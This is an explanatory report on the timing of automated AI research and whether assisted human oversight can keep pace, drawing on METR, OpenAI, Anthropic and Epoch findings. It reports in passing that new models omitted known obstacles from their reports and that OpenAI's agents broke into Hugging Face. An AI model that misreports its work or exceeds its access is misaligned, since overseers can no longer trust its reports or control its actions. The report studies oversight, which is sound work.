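# The timing of automated AI research and whether assisted human oversight can outlast it

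## What automating AI research means, and what overseeing it requires

Automating AI research means using AI to do some or all of the work of developing AI systems, from choosing ideas to analysing results. The leading AI companies pursue this openly, and their agents (AI programs that write code, run it and act on the output) already do much of the daily engineering. Full automation is the point at which AI can do all of this work without human help. This matters for safety because people have so far steered AI development by writing the code, watching the training runs and arguing over the results themselves. As AI takes over those jobs, people need another way to know what is happening and change it.

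Suppose an AI company's agents work overnight on an experiment. They propose a change to how a model learns, write the code, run the comparison, and leave a two-page report by morning. The reported gain is two points on a mathematics benchmark, a standard set of test problems. A researcher must decide whether to include the change in the company's next large training run. She did not choose the idea, has not seen the code, and has eleven other reports to read. What would she have to know and be able to do for her decision to count as oversight?

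A negative result would leave her no better off. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers what stood in the way of automation. One described an agent that tries a method from a paper and reports failure. The failure could mean that the method doesn't work or that the agent made a mistake. Agents have improved a great deal since then, which makes such mistakes rarer but doesn't show her which case she is facing.

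### The stages of the work, and how far AI does each

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and rank them, such as a technique that might raise performance or a guess about what caused some odd behaviour. They then design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Third, they run the experiments. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run occupies many machines at once, and someone has to watch it for signs of failure and step in. Finally, they analyse the results, which produces new ideas, and the cycle starts again.

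These stages take very different amounts of time. Owen's interviewees thought hypotheses and plans vital, but their accounts suggest that researchers spend little of a project on these and most of it on coding and debugging. So a company could automate most of the hours its researchers work while people still chose every idea. A system that chose the ideas would save few hours but would take over the direction of the research. AI can already do a little of this choosing. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

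Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into much smaller parts. O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the US, task by task, and economists use it to track automation. Its entry for computer scientists is too vague to use here, so three researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, drew up their own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. They then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The last column below applies their scale to the overnight experiment.

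| Level | What AI does, and what the person does | The overnight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI contributes nothing | The researcher does it all herself |
| 1, marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself stays the same | She asks a chatbot for the name of a function |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; the person mostly drives, and reviews everything | AI drafts some of the code and she reads every line |
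| 3, collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; the person makes the calls and joins the pieces up | AI writes the whole comparison; she picks the runs and puts the results together |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks in the evening for a way to raise the score and reads the report in the morning |
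| 5, autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement | The agents adopt the change and move on; she may hear of it later |

The Epoch researchers call their ratings "quite subjective", and each rating covers only one task, so an agent could reach level 5 at watching training runs while full automation of AI research was still a long way off. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has since adopted the scale for its own work and puts 26 per cent of its AI research and development at level 4. Its description of level 5, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, is broader than Epoch's. The system would find a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. The Epoch researchers also acknowledge that they based their list of tasks on how people do research now. AI systems doing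 research might not need some of those tasks (writing a memo of key takeaways, for instance) and might make progress in ways that nobody has listed.

### Understanding and informed control

Chan and colleagues define someone as having oversight of the research process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want. The definition combines a state, understanding, with an activity, control.

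The same authors separate four quantities that ordinary talk about "enough oversight" runs together. There is the oversight that the research needs, and there is the oversight that people actually do. The oversight gap is the difference:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight done

Oversight capacity is the expertise, time and tools available for oversight, whether or not anyone uses them. It needs its own term because unused capacity and insufficient capacity have different remedies. Suppose the twelve overnight reports need 40 hours of checking in total. The team has the skill and free time for 15 hours but, with a deadline coming, spends only 5. It could close 10 hours of the 35-hour gap immediately by using the capacity it already has. Chan and colleagues name cost and negligence among the reasons organisations don't do this. Closing the other 25 hours would take more reviewers,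 better tools, or research that needs less checking.

Hours are a crude measure of oversight capacity, because ten hours from a reviewer who cannot follow the mathematics add nothing. Capacity therefore includes expertise as well as time. It is also hard to determine how much oversight a piece of research needs, because oversight costs money and slows the work, and people weigh those drawbacks differently. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in the need and leave its absolute level open. Automation can raise or lower each of these quantities.

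The researcher might read only the report's summary, see the two-point gain, and click "approve". Or she might open the logs and find that the agents made twenty attempts at tuning the new method and only five at tuning the old one, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning. She then asks for a fair comparison and keeps the change out of the training run until she has it. If the new method still does well, the company's records could show the same name, date and approval in both cases. Approving the change from the summary alone is formal approval. Meaningful oversight requires that she understand enough to notice what is wrong and that she can change what happens. If the training run had started at six that morning, she could have found the flaw at nine but been too late to keep the change out.

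Both versions of her morning fit Epoch's level 4, which requires only that a person supervise, correct and approve. A company that reports its level of automation is describing how people and AI divide the work, and it would need separate evidence to show whether the supervisor understands that work.

### Assisting a person and replacing one

An assistance tool is an AI system that helps a person understand, check or decide, but leaves the decision to them. The researcher could give the report, the code and the logs to a language model and ask for the most likely reasons the result might be wrong, with the relevant log lines for each. The model flags the uneven tuning, and she reads the lines, agrees, and sends the experiment back. A month later, the company connects the same model to its approval queue and lets it accept any result it rates as sound. The model finds flaws as well as it did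 before, but it is no longer an assistance tool because it now makes the decision she used to make.

So whether a system assists a person or replaces her depends on the arrangement around it, and partly on habit. If she accepts the model's verdict every morning without opening a log, the decision is only formally hers. The problem grows as the work gets harder. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks the supervisor could not judge unaided. Many of those methods rely on AI to help the supervisor.

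### Date, speed and order

People who worry that automated research is coming "too soon" may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean the date it arrives. A date needs a stated level of automation and set of tasks, because a company could reach level 4 in coding years before it did in choosing ideas. Full automation is the clearest marker, though perhaps a late one. The Epoch researchers point out that a runaway acceleration could begin well before then, since AI would already be helping substantially. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

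Or they may mean the speed of progress afterwards, which is easily confused with the speed of research labour. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of research labour as help worth as much to a company as having its employees work five times faster. Progress need not become five times faster as a result, because experiments also need computing power, which extra labour does not supply. The speed of progress matters because it determines how long people have to react. Tom Davidson, who studies these scenarios at the non-profit Forethought, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that caution and slowness matter most in the period when the most extreme risks emerge.

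The remaining sense is the order in which AI takes over different kinds of work. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research makes them reliable, understandable and responsive to human intentions. Chan and colleagues suggest that capability research may be easier to speed up because safety is harder to measure, since a system that hides its misbehaviour can look like one that has improved. But they also describe a favourable order, in which AI learns to forecast attacks before it learns to help build weapons, leaving people better defended. Differential technological development is the policy of deliberately bringing about such an order by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

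The order in which full automation and oversight tools arrive can vary even if the date and speed of automation stay fixed. Two companies could reach full automation on the same day and accelerate at the same rate, but one could have good tools for checking the work while the other had none.

### An interim, a programme and an explosion

The idea that people and machines would work together for a while, and that machines would then do better alone, dates from the early decades of computing. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He acknowledged that this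 was a sample of one. He contrasted the partnership with systems that engineers had meant to automate completely, where the remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped", mainly doing what the machinery could not.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He was willing to concede that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would first do militarily significant thinking around 1980. That left perhaps five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he wrote that the "15 may be 10 or 500". The mixed period is this report's term for such an interim, when people and AI working together outperform either alone in some field.

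Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, turned the partnership into a research programme. He wanted to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. In his example, an architect's computer "clerk" calculates that one window of a planned building will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart's strategy was to go for the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He therefore recommended starting with a system to help computer programmers. This is already a loop of self-improvement, but it depends on people, who become more capable with each round.

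In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a loop that can run without people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument for an explosion needs a premise that Good did not spell out, that each improvement makes the next one easy enough for the process to keep going. Chan and colleagues mention shortages of computing power as one thing that could slow it. Good did not claim to know how later machines would work,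 since ultraintelligent machines would design them all: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Weak and strong recursion

Recursive self-improvement means a loop in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Writers use the term loosely, so in November 2026 Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in his own name, proposed splitting it in two. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and AI has helped to build AI for years. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even human beings don't qualify, since each generation passes on its knowledge but does not design better brains for its children.

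Ball was responding to a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely because researchers used AI as an assistant, and that people remained in control. The newspaper reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a fully autonomous process, which corresponds to Ball's strong recursion. Ball read the study as good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion, partly because he suspects people still specify most of the tasks. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

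Ball concludes that governments should not ban weak recursion, and his employer has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The distinction is still useful because it separates an old pattern in technology from something new. But it sorts cases by who plans and does the work, and oversight also depends on who understands that work. A laboratory where people set every goal and sign off on every result has only weak recursion, even if nobody there has opened a log in months. That laboratory would already fail Ball's own test, which is that people keep practical control of AI development and not just formal authority over it.

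## How much of AI research is automated in late 2026

Most of what the public knows about automated research comes from the companies that do it. METR's study of Anthropic, which Ball read as evidence of weak recursion, is one of the few exceptions. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. It also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

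METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The doubling it reported applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR calls that figure likely but would not be surprised if the true one were nearer 1.3 or 3. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR attributes the estimate to most of the project's staff and acknowledges disagreement among them. METR adds that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research tends to yield less as it goes on and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Some other input would have to grow remarkably to compensate.

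### How METR arrived at a factor of two

The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval does not account for every choice METR could have made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that under alternative choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

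To illustrate the drop with invented numbers, if Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If the right figure for the earlier period were 13.6 points, the same recent progress would give a ratio of only 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from a poor baseline. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a misleading comparison. METR's own list of limitations gives some support to the concern about the baseline, because it includes reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

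The result also depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its technical document for a released model, Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it added data from the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone with access only to the public models could reasonably see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate.

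METR has less evidence about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal when the acceleration began in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this estimate roughly implies that it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI.

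Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's overall gain.

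METR thinks the doubling could be an overestimate or an underestimate. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on vaguer work. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### What Anthropic withheld

Readers cannot retrace most of this reasoning. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to combine it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledges that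 the public therefore must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

The redactions matter most for the forecast of further progress. METR found no sign that limits on computing power, data or better algorithms would block progress over the following 12 months. But it says its understanding of these limits changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it is not confident in the conclusion. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits, so outside specialists, who might well have spotted a bottleneck that METR missed, cannot examine it.

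Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The safety argument is serious, but a company would want to hide the same facts from its competitors anyway, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

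METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and compared the public version with the private one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the public version said AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Yet the private text added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted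 in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public wording may have been literally true, but someone relying on it would have missed how close Anthropic thought it was to doubling its research speed, and how unsure it was whether it had already done so.

This was METR's second objection to an Anthropic risk report in six months. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That report relied on a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the newer report, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for this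 risk, but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models did so well on these tests that they no longer measured much.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy alongside her colleagues' assessment and thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands under the policy.

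### Measuring how much work agents do

Anthropic's index of how much of its research AI "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any tendency of Claude to overrate or underrate its part in a task would bias the index, and an outsider would need the underlying records to find the error. The change is probably more informative than the level, provided the models rated both months in the same way.

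Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day into its shared codebase as they had in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) found that if each line is as good and as concise as before, all of his economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. The gain is smaller if agents write longer or worse code than people used to. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and although Claude checked the mathematics, no person other than Kwa did.

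OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives the company's latest count of the hours its agents run. In May they ran for about half an eight-hour workday per researcher per day. By October they ran for 5.7 workdays, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost $23,000. By mid-October, more than a tenth of researchers had run at least 16 agents at once. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power.

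Those figures measure what goes into research, and OpenAI's measure of what comes out, the capability of its models, has risen much less. ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index. That is about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although the comparison is loose because the periods and sets of models differ. Much of the elevenfold rise in agent time is also too recent to have contributed to a finished model.

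### Carrying out a task

The best evidence concerns execution, meaning work on a task that someone has already defined. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the rate at which its agents succeeded on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. In October, about two thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed a person to step in.

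OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they stop giving agents the jobs agents do badly, the success rate rises even though the agents haven't improved. The rate can also fall, because people tend to give harder work to agents they have come to trust.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Agents' estimated success on their own |
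|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

Agents are good at monitoring a run that someone else has set up, but much worse at building the systems around it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* shows a similar pattern across broader groups of tasks, with 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. Owen's interviewees spent most of their time on coding and debugging, so agents are weakest at some of the work that takes researchers the most time.

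OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. Writing research and infrastructure code was by far the largest use in the company's September figures, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Agents had also taken over much of the debugging help that colleagues used to give each other, and one team had ended its human-staffed support sessions. An agent that fails to finish a job alone may still do most of it, which fits METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers benefit from AI mainly as an assistant.

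OpenAI also assessed this ability in its safety tests of two new models, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. The card rates the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement, the level below "Critical", while GPT-6.2 Sol falls short of High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released externally. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This is a strong endorsement of the model as an assistant, though the sample was small and the human engineer was hypothetical.

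### Judging the result

OpenAI's researchers described some agent output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it, and TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can need substantial correction. Staff also think they are still better than agents at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. According to the November system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra was. For the researcher with twelve overnight reports, such an omission is harder to catch than a bug because nothing on the page looks wrong.

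Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to assess the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases are too few to support a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since July. But the experiment shows that an agent can get every step to run and still produce research that an expert would not accept, a distinction that OpenAI's success rates tend to blur.

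Ramez Naam makes a broader version of the point in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He argues that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real research, and he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR partly agrees, limiting its estimate to well-specified tasks and saying it is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer ones. Naam wrote in September, before OpenAI reported that its agents' success on work from its own researchers had doubled since March. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a flat trend in execution, even allowing for changes in what people delegate. They aren't evidence against his view on judgement, because they cover tasks that a person had already thought worth doing.

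### Choosing what to work on

People still set almost all of the priorities. In OpenAI's September report, researchers rarely asked agents to do high-level planning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people continued to set priorities, assess results and decide what to develop or deploy. According to McCandlish, METR similarly found that AI at Anthropic cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

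OpenAI also asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. The pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

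This is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. It consists of a few people's recollections of who thought of what, and people may well remember a joint idea as their own. Credit is also harder to assign when an idea comes out of a long exchange. Still, the shift happened between two consecutive models, in the stage of the work where Licklider expected people to stay in charge longest. One pretraining researcher told OpenAI they were better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

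People have used their control over priorities to put more effort into safety. OpenAI reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The company hired new staff and moved existing researchers to safety work, and the growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The total covers all safety research and does not separate out the weeks spent checking what agents had done. Agent work that might need checking grew much faster, about elevenfold per researcher between May and October.

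## How automated research speeds itself up, and what the starting date changes

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic today use agents to help build the next model, which then makes better agents possible. On its own, this would speed up the work with every round. But researchers try the easiest promising ideas first, so each improvement tends to take more work than the last. Whether automated research accelerates, and how much time people have to check it along the way, depend on which effect is stronger.

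### The feedback loop

AI improves when developers use more computing power or better software. Software here means everything apart from the chips, including model design, the training method, the choice of data and the tools around the finished model. More computing power requires factories and data centres, which take time to build. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) therefore asked how fast AI could improve through software alone, with the number of chips fixed, once AI research was fully automated.

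Suppose a company's automated researchers find a way to run the same model on half the computing power. The company can now run twice as many researchers on the same chips. The larger workforce finds the next improvement, and the number doubles again. Some improvements make each researcher more capable instead of reducing the computing power it needs. Eth and Davidson count such an improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of researchers would.

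They illustrate the two possible outcomes with a toy example in which progress consists of writing papers. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency, so after two months there is the equivalent of two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months for it. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before, the pace stays constant.

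Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the research anyone has ever done in the field:

software quality ∝ (cumulative research input)^r

One more doubling of software therefore requires the cumulative input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. After full automation, the workforce doing that research has also doubled. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in time:

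length of the next doubling ÷ length of this one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress fizzles out.

### Five doublings and a quarterly review

Suppose the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes six months, the number of chips stays fixed, and research effort is proportional to software quality. A safety board reviews the company's systems at the end of every third month. Five doublings make the software 32 times as good.

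| r | Length of each doubling, in months | Total | Reviews in total | Reviews during the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months | 5 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 months | 8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months | 19 | 6 |

At r = 2, the fifth doubling begins and ends between the reviews at months 15 and 18. By month 18, the software has doubled more than twice since the board last met, so the board's findings from month 15 describe a system that the company has since replaced. The first doubling takes six months in all three cases, so the board could learn little from it about which case it was in.

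The length of that first doubling matters too. Eth and Davidson use one month as an illustration. At r = 3, the next four doublings would then take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. At r = 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress became much slower, so even a loop that eventually slows down could give people a very hard first year.

When r is above 1, the formula also breaks down eventually. At r = 2, it gives infinitely many doublings in about 20 months. Software can't improve without limit on a fixed set of chips, so r must fall at some point. Eth and Davidson don't know how far software could improve before that happened, but they see no reason to expect the limit to be just above the level of the first systems that can replace human researchers.

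### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation because humans have been improving AI software for years. The calculation compares how fast the software improved with how fast the research effort grew. Eth and Davidson's most relevant case is an Epoch AI analysis of computer vision, which measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

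Epoch's central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve one kind of logic problem, though these fields have less in common with today's AI. Eth and Davidson then adjusted upwards to a best guess of between 1 and 4, because the studies mostly measured efficiency and missed both new abilities and gains from techniques that developers apply after the main training.

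They adjusted their estimate downwards because researchers had made this progress while computing power was growing quickly. More chips allow more and larger experiments, and each increase in computing power may have made new, easy discoveries possible. With a fixed number of chips, their best guess for r falls to roughly 0.5 to 2. They were hesitant to give a probability, but put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60 per cent, provided that people don't act to prevent it.

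All three rows of the table lie within the range of 0.5 to 2, so the safety board cannot tell from the estimate whether to expect five reviews or nineteen. The adjustments are also judgements, and each is large enough to move r to the other side of 1. The historical data make an explosion plausible, but they don't show that it is the more likely outcome.

### What could slow the loop

Computing power is the most disputed limit. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a company with a thousand times as many automated researchers but no more chips cannot run a thousand times as many experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But if new abilities appear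 only in large models, useful experiments will have to grow with the models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version of the problem. It cites evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, automated researchers could invent excellent algorithms that add nothing until their company has enough chips to use them. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large scales because they knew more chips were coming. If the number of chips were fixed, they might look for other kinds and find them, and the shortage of hardware might then slow the loop less than the evidence suggests.

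Training also limits the pace of progress, because the main training run for a leading model can last several months, however quickly anyone thinks of the next improvement. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 75 per cent as long, they will fit into eight months. But the company cannot also use those gains to make the model more capable, so progress accelerates less. Eth and Davidson expect this limit to delay an explosion without preventing it.

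Diminishing returns can also set in abruptly if AI is good at only some kinds of improvement. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power of a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the run would still need half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when the process AI can't improve uses most of the computing power. The possible gain from an individual improvement can also be small. A program that already gets 50 per cent of a chip's possible performance can at most double its performance.

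*Automating AI Research*, by Jack Clark, collects some results that fit this pattern. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. In another test, agents further train small published models to do well on benchmarks. The best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent that spring, compared with 51 per cent for the versions made by the models' own developers. An agent learns at once whether a program runs faster, but most decisions in AI research don't give such quick, clear feedback.

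The remaining limit is work that AI cannot do. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. But people would probably move to the tasks that AI couldn't do. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI took over 95 per cent of the tasks, the remaining 5 per cent could get 20 times as much human effort as before. Another possibility, which CSET calls an expanding pie, is that whenever AI takes over one kind of work, further progress requires a new kind that only people can do. Research may then go very fast with people still at its centre.

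Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that a shortage of original ideas will hold AI back for long. He thinks that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but that the field mostly advances by enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Systems that could do only this would still improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with new ideas.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

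The calculation with r describes the situation after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, asked in September 2026 how strong the loop is now, with people still doing much of the work. They looked for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the supply of researchers, chips and other outside inputs stops growing. This happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

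return on research × extra research effort from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

The return on research is the counterpart of r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimated the last quantity at about 6.5 from the link between computing power and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent, doubling it about every five points.

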